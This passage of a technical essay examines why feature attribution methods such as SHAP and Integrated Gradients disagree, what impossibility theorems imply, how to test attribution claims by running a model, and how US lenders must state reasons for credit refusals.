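| Method | Income | Job tenure | Larger magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.1 | +0.2 | Job tenure |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.0 | −0.8 | Income |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may disagree more about complex models because "the true explanation" is harder to find. That may explain some disagreement with LIME, which approximates the model with a simpler one. It doesn't explain the disagreement in this table, where both rows are exact and the methods measure different things.

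Practitioners rarely resolve disagreements between explanations on these grounds. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements at work. In a separate study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date, a match with intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Matching intuition is an especially poor reason in an audit, because it favors explanations that hide surprising behavior.

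Later work has mostly tried to explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a reference, a path, a way of assigning outputs to coalitions and a way of altering inputs. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations of the same kind to how methods treat absent features and how they handle interactions. It also searches for regions of the data where these choices make little difference. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, adds that the same method can give different explanations when its settings change, and that different references can serve different scientific questions.

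These findings suggest an order in which an analyst can remove the possible causes of a disagreement, checking after each one whether the scores agree.

| Change | What it means if the disagreement disappears |
|---|---|
| Use the same output scale and the same features | The methods were explaining different outputs or dividing them among different parts |
| Use the same reference and treatment of absent features | They were making different comparisons |
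| Use more samples, or compute the scores exactly | At least one estimate had a large error |

If two complete methods still disagree, they probably divide interactions differently, as the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients do for a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. Plain gradients may still disagree with both because they measure rates of change.

The number of features can greatly affect how closely attribution methods agree. For photographs divided into regions, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP. For individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. The two comparisons also used different methods, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the features alone.

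Additive models can reveal real errors. They have no interactions to divide, so if the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients differ for the same output and reference, one computation is wrong. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used models that are sums of known terms, and derived the correct attributions from those terms. They compared these with the output of LIME, SHAP and three other methods on thousands of synthetic tasks. All the methods eventually failed, especially when some terms combined several features.

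*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explainers agree about them. This may produce models that are easier to describe. But because the training rewarded agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence for an explanation, nor is it evidence about a model trained without the reward.

Other researchers look for a measure that picks the best explanation. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows a diabetes prediction for which SHAP gives body mass index a negative score and Integrated Gradients gives it a positive one. Both scores could be right if the methods used different references, and a quality measure can't choose between the two comparisons until the claim specifies one.

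Rawal and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output across real data. This avoids running the model on impossible combinations of features, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores, as conditioning can. The measure therefore suits claims about which features carry information about the output better than claims about which ones the model uses.

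Reporting only what several methods agree on does not replace this analysis. Gradients and SmoothGrad are so similar that their agreement adds little, and most of the methods may measure something irrelevant to the claim. A claim about a score as defined depends only on the named method. If the claim is about the effect of editing an entry, the analyst can test the methods' competing predictions by running the model.

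## Checking the statement against the model's behaviour

Two models use a single feature, whose reference value is 0 and whose actual value is 1:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$$

Both outputs go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in each model. The statement "The feature raised the output relative to the reference" passes the invariance test and is true of both models. But at the input, $f$ has slope +1 and $g$ has slope −2.

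| Value of the feature | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of $f$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Output of $g$ | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.77 |

Applicants who learn that this feature counted in their favor might reasonably try to increase it, which would help them under $f$ but hurt them under $g$.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that such cases are a general problem for complete and linear methods, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The paper treats the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores but doesn't run the model, and wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, such as $H_0$, that the output rises with income, and $H_1$, that it falls. A test is any rule, possibly randomized, that uses the scores to choose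 between them.

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ when $H_0$ is true and $1-p$ when $H_1$ is true. These add up to 1, which is therefore the standard for random guessing. The theorem puts the same ceiling on every test that uses the scores:

$$\min_{F \in H_0} P(\text{test chooses } H_0) \;+\; \min_{F \in H_1} P(\text{test chooses } H_1) \;\le\; 1$$

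Each minimum is over all models that fit the hypothesis, so it measures how well the test performs on the hardest of those models.

The theorem requires a class of possible models rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It also requires the reference to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses are about. If the question were only whether the output is lower at the reference than at the input, the score in a one-feature model would be enough to tell.

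The one-feature case shows why the ceiling holds. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 0$, the score is $F(1) - F(0)$. A model can have any behaviour between 0.9 and 1.1, rising or falling, and still have any score $s$, because it can bend between 0 and 0.9 so that $F(0) = F(1) - s$. A ReLU network can do this because it can represent any function made of finitely many connected straight pieces. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same score. A test that uses only the score must return $H_0$ with the same probability $q$ for both, so it is right with probability $q$ for one and $1-q$ for the other. Adding a separate function of each remaining feature extends the construction to models with more features.

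The theorem implies that, for recourse (advice on how to get a better result), no reading of the scores can guarantee better than a guess at whether to raise or lower a feature. It has a similar consequence for a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on something it should ignore, such as the background of a photograph. In the earlier model $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, the feature scores 1 at $x=2$, although small changes to it there don't affect the output. In the model $4x(1-x)$, the feature scores 0 at $x=1$, where the slope is −4.

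### Worst cases and ordinary models

One objection is that these are worst cases. The theorem shows only that, for any given test, the class contains some pair of models on which the test fails. The test need not fail on every trained model, and training may favor smoother functions than the ones in the proof.

The scores can also fail for models that aren't contrived. Suppose the output rises as a feature goes from 0 to ½, then falls symmetrically from ½ to 1. A medical risk model might show the reverse pattern for body weight, with risk lowest in the middle. The background is a group of people spread evenly over the range, and each person's score is their output minus the group's average output. Someone at 0.4 and someone at 0.6 have the same output, and so the same score, but opposite slopes. Everyone can be paired this way, so the sign of the score gives the right direction for exactly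 half of the people.

The alternative to relying on attribution scores is to run the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* argues that once the user has defined the question concretely, running the model repeatedly can outperform many of the more complicated attribution methods. The runs directly measure what the user wants to know, yet people often use scores for questions that a few runs would answer.

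### When scores are enough

In a linear model, if $x_i - x_i'$ isn't zero, dividing a feature's score by it gives the feature's weight, which predicts the effect of any change to that feature. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere and the theorem applies only to richer classes of models.

The plain gradient also describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in any differentiable model. Its accuracy for larger changes depends on the curvature. For $g$, the gradient of −2 predicts that lowering the feature from 1 to 0.9 raises the output by 0.2, and the actual rise is 0.17. For a change from 1 to 0.5, the predicted rise is 1 and the actual rise is 0.25. For a change from 1 to 0, the predicted rise is 2, but the output falls by 1.

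Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the negative result to gradients, which aren't complete and so fall outside the earlier theorem. They begin with a set of functions that the model might be. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contain those that give the observed output at the input, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also give the same explanation. An explanation is informative if

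$$R(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

where $R$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. Ruling out a few functions is not enough. What remains has to be less flexible than before.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, because one can always bend such a function in a tiny region around the input to give it the required gradient without changing its outputs at other points in a sample. Gradients are also uninformative if the model is known to stay within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of some linear function, because tiny, steep ripples can give it almost any gradient. They become informative if the model's slope and curvature are small enough. SHAP explanations are uninformative about decision trees in general,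 but informative if the trees are shallow. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose such properties, or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

They also call current explanations "meaningless" without these assurances, but they are not using the word in its measurement-theoretic sense. The sign of a gradient does not depend on the units, and it correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. Their result is about what an explanation reveals about the function as a whole, which someone asking about one small change may not need to know.

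Some developers have responded by avoiding the theorem's premises, as in *Prospector Heads* (2024), which presents an attribution method that is deliberately neither complete nor linear in the usual sense. The proof that scores can fail then doesn't apply, but this isn't evidence that the scores succeed, as the result for gradients shows. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a different theorem with a similar name, about ranking correlated features when several models fit equally well. That theorem limits claims about the task, not about how one model responds.

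### A score of zero for everyone

If a single explanation can mislead, it is tempting to rely on many. Scientists often discard features whose average absolute SHAP score over a dataset is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a model can depend on a feature that scores zero for every possible person in the data. Their example has data lying on a ring, and they used an optimisation program to construct it, but nine cells are enough to produce the same effect:

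| | Low savings | Medium savings | High savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | (3) | −1 | (3) |
| Medium income | 0 | (0) | 0 |
| High income | (−3) | 1 | (−3) |

The numbers are the model's outputs. The data contain equal numbers of people in the four cells without brackets and nobody in the bracketed cells. Among people with medium savings, the output is 2 points higher for those with a high income than for those with a low income, so the model uses income.

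The next example is someone with a low income and medium savings, with the whole dataset as the background. The model's average output over the dataset is 0. Fixing income at "low" and drawing savings from the background raises the average to 1, because the two outputs of 3 outweigh the −1. So income adds 1 if it is fixed first. If savings are fixed first, the average stays at 0, and fixing income then lowers it to −1. The Shapley value for income is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0. The same cancellation happens for people with high incomes. Income also scores 0 for the other two groups, because all their relevant averages are 0.

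The cancellation depends on the outputs in brackets, which are for people who don't exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature can safely be discarded if it scores zero on the "extended support", which includes every combination of the features' individual values. In the example, income scores +2 or −2 in the four corners.

An analyst can sample from these combinations by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores. Shuffling puts a quarter of the people in the corners, so income's average absolute score rises from 0 to 0.5. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out because it covers only the scores for a single input, and this method uses scores for many.

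Scores are rarely exactly zero, so there is also an approximate version. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, the model has $d$ features, and a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. With 10 features and an average score of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.1. With an average score of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is uninformative for outputs between 0 and 1. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its estimation error. Both bounds limit the average error over the shuffled people, so the error could be larger among real people.

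### An irrelevant feature with the higher score

A group of researchers including Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang makes a more direct attack on SHAP scores. They argue that even an exact score can rank a feature that has no bearing on a prediction above one that determines it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, use a small decision tree with two yes-or-no features:

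| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). As long as $x_1$ stays at 1, the output is 1 for any value of $x_2$. The researchers call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Here the only such set contains $x_1$ alone, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not.

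The SHAP scores here assume that all four inputs are equally likely. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed, 1.25 with $x_2$ fixed, and 1 with both fixed.

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

The irrelevant feature gets the whole score because it matters a great deal when $x_1$ is 0, and the averages include those cases.

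If the three outputs are only labels for classes, the scores already fail the invariance test. Relabelling −0.5, 1 and 1.5 as 0, 1 and 2 keeps their order but changes the scores to −0.25 and 0.25. But the problem also arises without class labels. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) acknowledge the criticism that treating classes as numbers is artificial, and give a similar model whose outputs vary continuously. Its scores at (1, 1) are 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, although changing the second again has no effect as long as the first keeps its value.

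Their repair keeps the Shapley formula but gives a coalition a value of 1 if its features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they aren't. In the example, the coalitions containing $x_1$ have a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this definition a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The new scores also stay the same under any relabelling that keeps the explained prediction distinct from the others, but they no longer measure how much the output changed or in which direction.

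The repaired scores can also be harder to compute. For some logical circuits, the usual scores can be computed quickly, but computing the repaired ones is NP-hard, which means that no fast general algorithm is known. A version that takes less computation replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction is the same as for the input and 0 otherwise, then runs the usual software. On six small decision trees from earlier work designed to expose SHAP's failures, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and this version never did. Because of how the trees were designed, 43 in 112 isn't an estimate of how often the error happens elsewhere, and the replacement version isn't guaranteed to avoid it.

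A third version, nuSHAP, checks whether a set of features is sufficient using only a sample of inputs. In tests on tabular data and handwritten digits, Marques-Silva and colleagues found essentially no correlation between its rankings and SHAP's. They take this as further evidence against SHAP, but the evidence is weak because the two scores measure different things. A set can also look sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample.

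The main reply to the criticism as a whole is that SHAP and logical relevance answer different questions. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues themselves say in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) that SHAP measures contributions to an expected value, while their scores measure how often a feature is critical, as a voter is when their vote decides an election. Asking why an output differs from the average is different from asking which features guarantee that output. Logical relevance is also all or nothing, so a feature that changes the prediction for one combination of values in a billion is relevant, even if that combination could never occur.

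The reply defends the score as defined, but it doesn't justify using the score to predict what an edit would do. At (1, 1), changing $x_2$ alone does nothing, and changing $x_1$ alone raises the output from 1 to 1.5, so relevance correctly identifies which change affects the output and the SHAP scores don't. But relevance can also get this wrong. Suppose a model approves anyone with a steady income or savings, and an applicant has both. Either feature is sufficient for approval, so both are relevant, but removing just one of them changes nothing.

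### Running the check

A direct check tests the claim as worded. For example, a report might note that income has a positive score and conclude that earning up to $10,000 more would have raised the model's output for an applicant. To check this, the analyst runs the model on that applicant's record with incomes up to $10,000 higher. The record has to be that applicant's because a higher income might affect the output differently for someone else.

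The next decision is which other entries should change along with income. If the claim is about the income entry alone, all the others stay the same. If it is about actually earning more, any entry that depends on income, such as the ratio of debt to income, has to change too. These two checks give different results in the earlier example of pay and bonuses.

The claim should also determine the range of changes to test. With the model $g$, lowering the feature from 1 raises the output above its present level if the reduction is smaller than ⅔, but a larger reduction lowers it below that level. A check that covers only changes of 10% would support "a small reduction raises the output" but would not test larger reductions.

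How many runs this takes depends on what the analyst knows about the model:

- **Decision trees and forests:** The output changes only where a tree splits on the feature. One run between each pair of neighbouring split points, plus one beyond each end, covers every possible value.
- **A known limit on the slope:** If the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit, runs spaced $h$ apart and including both ends can miss the highest output by at most $Lh/2$.
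- **A known limit on the curvature:** If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, the most they can miss is $Mh^2/8$, because the output is flat at a peak inside the range.
- **Neither:** With values drawn at random, 20 runs have a 12% chance of missing a stretch that covers a tenth of the range. It takes 29 runs to bring this below 5%.

For $g$ between 0 and 1, the slope is at most 4 and the curvature is 6. Finding its highest output to within 0.01 takes 201 evenly spaced runs using the limit on slope, but only 10 using the limit on curvature. The curvature method needs a run at each end, because the output may peak there without being flat.

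Before running anything, the analyst should write down which result would refute the claim.

| Claim | Runs | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting income to its reference value would lower this applicant's output | One, with income at the reference value | An output that is the same or higher |
| Any raise of up to $10,000 would increase the output | Incomes spaced over the range | A single income at which the output is no higher than now |
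| Some raise of up to $10,000 would lead to approval | The same | No approval anywhere, with runs close enough together to rule out a missed one |
| Changing the postcode alone can't affect this applicant's output | Every postcode the model accepts | Any change in the output |
| A $10,000 raise would increase the output for at least 95% of applicants | One for each of 59 randomly chosen applicants | Seven or more exceptions |

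In the last row, the chance of seven or more exceptions would be about 3% if the claim were true. If none of the 59 applicants is an exception, the sample supports the claim at the usual 5% level. One to six exceptions leave the claim undecided, and the analyst needs a larger sample, with its size fixed in advance.

Checking a claim about several features at once takes many more runs, since testing every combination of 10 values for each of five features takes 100,000. The analyst can sample combinations at random instead, but finding no counterexample then supports a claim about most combinations, not all.

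## Wording the conclusion of a review

The people who act on a review often read only a sentence or two of it, so those sentences have to include the conditions under which they are true. This template has a place for each condition:

> In [model and version], [features and kind of comparison] for [input], compared with [reference], measured in [output scale] by [method], with [error].

For the applicant described by income, debt and postcode, the review could conclude: "For this applicant, debt contributed more than income to the log-odds of repayment in version 3 of the lender's repayment model. The contributions are Shapley values measured against the reference applicant on file, with no sampling error."

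Leaving out any part allows a reader to conclude more than the scores support.

| Part left out | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Any accurate model, including next year's, would put debt above income |
| Input | Debt outranks income for every applicant |
| Output scale | Debt also outranks income in probability, where the order reverses |
| Reference | Debt would still outrank income in a comparison with somebody else |
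| Method | Debt has the larger effect on its own, although income does (2 against 1 in log-odds) |
| Error | A single sampled run that gave this order has settled it |
| Kind of comparison | The bare scores, 2.5 and 2.0, can also be set beside another model's scores |

A writer can leave out a detail if the claim holds regardless of that detail. A report on one model can also state the version, reference and method once at the top, so the sentences about its findings can be shorter.

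"Raised" and "lowered" are claims about sign, and "contributed more than" is a claim about order. "Would" is a prediction about what happens after a change, so supporting it requires running the model with that change. "Relies on", "drives" and "is important for" don't correspond to any one comparison, so a reviewer should ask the author to replace them.

### Six draft claims about one applicant

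Suppose a draft report on this applicant contains six claims, based on exact Shapley values and a single reference applicant. "Meaningless" in the table has its technical sense. The last two rewordings assume that the runs produced the results described.

| Draft claim | Verdict | Deciding check | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode contributed most | True on every increasing output scale | Dominance over income and over debt | "Compared with the reference applicant, postcode had the highest Shapley value" |
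| Debt contributed more than income | Meaningless without a scale | Recomputing in probability reverses the order | "Compared with the reference applicant, and measured in log-odds, debt contributed more than income" |
| Postcode contributed 2.25 times as much as income | Meaningless without a scale | Recomputing in probability gives 1.64 | "Compared with the reference applicant, postcode's Shapley value was at least 1.6 times income's, in both log-odds and probability" |
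| All three raised the output | True on every increasing output scale | Each feature raises the output in every coalition | "Compared with the reference applicant's entries, this applicant's income, debt and postcode each raised the estimated chance of repayment" |
| Lowering debt would change the decision | Meaningful, but the scores don't support it | Running the model with less debt | "With debt $5,000 lower and all other entries unchanged, the model made the same decision" |
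| This model relies on postcode more than another does | Meaningless without a shared unit | Whether log-odds have the same use in both models | "Among the same 1,000 applicants, switching to the reference postcode changed more decisions by this model than by the other" |

The rewording about all three features names the outcome, which any claim about signs must do. It also avoids the phrase "more debt" because this applicant may owe less than the reference applicant.

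For the claim about lowering debt, the Shapley values come from model outputs at only two debt figures, the applicant's and the reference applicant's. Swapping one for the other lowers the log-odds from 7 to 4, which would turn an approval into a refusal if the cut-off were 5. This shows the effect of that swap, but not of lowering the debt by $5,000, which may not have been tested.

The count of changed decisions avoids the problem of unequal logits, but it depends on how many decisions are close to the cut-off. A model that refuses nearly everyone has few of these, so its count can be low even if postcode changes its output a lot. The report should therefore give both models' approval rates.

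If the scores are estimated by sampling, some of the permitted wordings would have to be weaker. With 20 samples per feature, the ratio of 2.25 would have a 95% interval of roughly 1.75 to 2.75, even in log-odds. An accurate statement of the ranking would be "postcode scored highest, and the samples don't establish whether debt or income came second".

### The ten-item reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey includes a ten-item checklist for studies that report attribution scores. Under the checklist, authors should state the choices that define the scores. The survey groups these choices into five kinds.

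| Choice | Question | Answer for the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | The entry takes the reference applicant's value |
| Reference | Compared with what? | One named applicant |
| Path | Along what route from the reference to the input? | The Shapley value doesn't use one |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | The Shapley value doesn't use one |
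| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | The Shapley value doesn't use one |

The last row is for methods that divide the output among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the input.

These are the right questions to ask about how a method works, and many reports leave them out. They don't cover the output scale, though, so an analyst who had the model and all five answers still couldn't tell whether the loan scores should be 2.0, 2.5 and 4.5 or 0.271, 0.163 and 0.445. For classifiers with several classes, the survey assumes the output is one class's logit. On that scale, a shift that leaves every prediction unchanged can change all the scores.

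The five choices also don't determine which comparisons are justified. Someone can disclose every assumption and still wrongly write "twice as much" about an output that only ranks applicants.

The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods concerns the scores of a single method. It doesn't show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although the survey also cites it for that claim. For a checklist, the theorem implies that full disclosure doesn't make a score a prediction of what an edit would do.

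A reviewer can add a line to each explanation saying which comparisons are permitted. For the loan applicant, it might read: "The signs of the scores and postcode's rank as the top feature hold on any increasing output scale. The other rankings and all ratios apply to the log-odds scale. These scores can be compared with other applicants' scores only in log-odds and against the same reference. They can't be compared with scores from other models."

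### The reasons a US lender must give

Millions of people could receive a top-$k$ statement, without knowing it, when a lender refuses them credit. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under the rule, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

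Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

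The notice amounts to an unsigned list of the top $k$ features, usually four or fewer, with no scores or stated reference. The reasons are claims about the lender's system, not about the world. A lender must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The reasons a lender gives for refusing an application must also describe the process that led to the refusal. If an applicant passes the scoring model and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review, not the model's attribution scores. Passing on the key factors behind a credit bureau's score is also not enough, because those factors explain the bureau's model, whose output may be only one input to the lender's model.

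The CFPB describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons but doesn't require any particular method. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. For a scorecard that adds up points, each shortfall is the factor's Shapley value, computed with the chosen group as the background, with the sign reversed.

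The two groups can produce different reasons. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 150:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 15 | 75 | 35 |
| Income | 30 | 50 | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 28 | 18 | 20 | 10 |
| Recent accounts | 15 | 22 | 7 | 33 | 18 |
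| Total | 95 | 155 | 60 | 180 | 85 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name income and length of residence under the first method, and payment history and income under the second. The commentary allows either list. The first seems the better answer to "why was I refused?", because it compares the applicant with people who only just qualified. Improving on the factors in either list would not guarantee approval. If the applicant matched the borderline group on income and length of residence, the total would be 133, which is still a refusal.

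A lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method. This is easy to apply to a scorecard, where every factor has its own points. In a model with interactions, a factor has no points of its own until somebody picks an attribution method, so there is nothing definite for the results to be similar to. The commentary leaves several other matters to the lender:

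- **Output scale:** whether to rank the factors by their effect on log-odds, probability or something else.
- **Grouping:** whether three loans count as one factor or three, which can decide whether debt makes the list.
- **Error:** how sure the lender must be that the fourth factor really outranks the fifth.
- **Effect of a change:** whether improving the listed factors would have led to approval.

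A reviewer can check all of these, and should ask the lender to fix its answers before it sees any applicant's scores.

#### Where the rule stands in late 2026

Regulation B changed in 2026, but its requirement to give a statement of reasons apparently did not. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a final rule of April 22, 2026, which ended liability for policies with unjustified discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It lists no change to the statement of reasons. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Two organisations sued over the same three changes on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), so the lawsuit doesn't challenge the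 duty to give reasons.

Lenders have lost guidance about complex models. A 2022 CFPB circular, quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, told them they couldn't excuse a failure to comply by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, along with another on the proper use of sample forms. It withdrew 67 documents that day. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the agency cited a general policy of not issuing guidance and didn't question what the documents said. An opaque model is still a poor excuse, because the rule itself has no exception for one.

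Bank examiners have a newer framework, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued on November 4, 2026. The OCC announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new term for AI, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises it. Using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, though AI's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The framework sets no enforceable standards.

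The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, as NJTODAY.NEWS reports in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Lenders already owe applicants reasons, so the audits would probably add more than the guarantee would, if the auditors examined how lenders choose those reasons.

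From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. A full list of inputs needs no reference, output scale or ranking, so it avoids the problems of attribution scores. An applicant can use the list to find out that the bank has the wrong income on file, but not to learn which of 200 correct entries mattered.

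### Useful and legitimate conclusions

An accurate notice can still be inadequate for the person who receives it. Roberts and colleagues distinguish three conditions that information should meet before a decision depends on it. It must be meaningful, in the sense of invariance. It must be useful, meeting the needs of the person or organisation that asked for it. It must also be legitimate, meaning that people collect and use it within the legal, organisational, cultural and historical constraints on the decision. Only meaningfulness has a precise definition, and the other two may depend on each other.

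How useful a conclusion is depends on the reader. "Postcode contributed most" is useful to an auditor who suspects that postcode is a proxy for race. It is of little use to an applicant who wants to qualify next month and doesn't plan to move. That applicant would learn more from a run of the model showing that $3,000 less debt leads to approval, even if debt has the lowest attribution score.

A false statement can be useful too. Roberts and colleagues point out that an absurd result may expose an error in measurement or recording. If a report states that income contributed 1,000 times as much as savings, the most likely explanation is that someone entered an amount in dollars when the model uses thousands of dollars. The claim would then be false about the applicant, but it could help the developer find the error.

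Whether a list of reasons is legitimate depends mostly on how the lender chose it. A lender could compute both lists for every applicant and send whichever one omits an embarrassing factor. Each list follows a method that the commentary accepts, and each could be accurate as a comparison with its own group. But the lender is choosing the comparison group by the result it gives, which defeats the purpose of a rule that forbids leaving out a principal reason. A reviewer couldn't detect this from a single notice and would have to examine the lender's procedure and many notices together.

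### How analysts respond to the scores

The advice to give no more than four reasons is a judgement about usefulness, and researchers can test such judgements by watching people work. For example, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight treatments of absent features in a study published in April 2026. The participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky. They saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of Shapley values with written reasons derived from those values. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The layout was the same for all eight treatments.

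The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means better odds than the average explanation.

| Treatment of absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Set to the mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Drawn uniformly from the range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
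| Drawn together from real cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Drawn separately from real cases | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditioning on the present features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Taken from altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Drawn from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The lack of a statistically significant difference in accuracy doesn't prove that explanations have no effect, because the intervals are wide. The 95% interval is about 0.53 to 1.09 for features drawn together from real cases, which is compatible with meaningful harm, and about 0.8 to 1.7 for features drawn separately, which is compatible with a meaningful benefit.

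Three of the treatments raised the odds of confidence by about half or more. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, which is a little strong given the odds ratio of 1.02 for uniform draws. But they are right to worry that people may trust a model more without making better decisions. The largest increase came with conditioning, which can give a high score to a feature that the model never uses. A lender therefore can't cite its analysts' confidence as evidence that an explanation describes the model.

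The analysts also seem to have followed the model when it was wrong. For each one-unit increase in the model's error on the study's scale, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, while the odds of higher confidence fell by only 20%. Some of those cases may have been hard for both people and the model, so the explanations didn't necessarily cause the mistakes. Still, the analysts could see the explanations and mostly didn't become suspicious.

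Short explanations, which concentrated the scores on a few features, were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that people find them easier to use. This doesn't refute the advice about four reasons, because the participants were analysts at work rather than refused applicants, and confidence is not the same as understanding.

The study used a fixed presentation, so it can't show whether more careful wording would help. A direct test would give two groups the same scores. One group would read "debt contributed more than income", and the other would read the version that names the log-odds and the reference applicant. Both would then predict what the model does when debt or income changes, and say when the scores don't allow a prediction.
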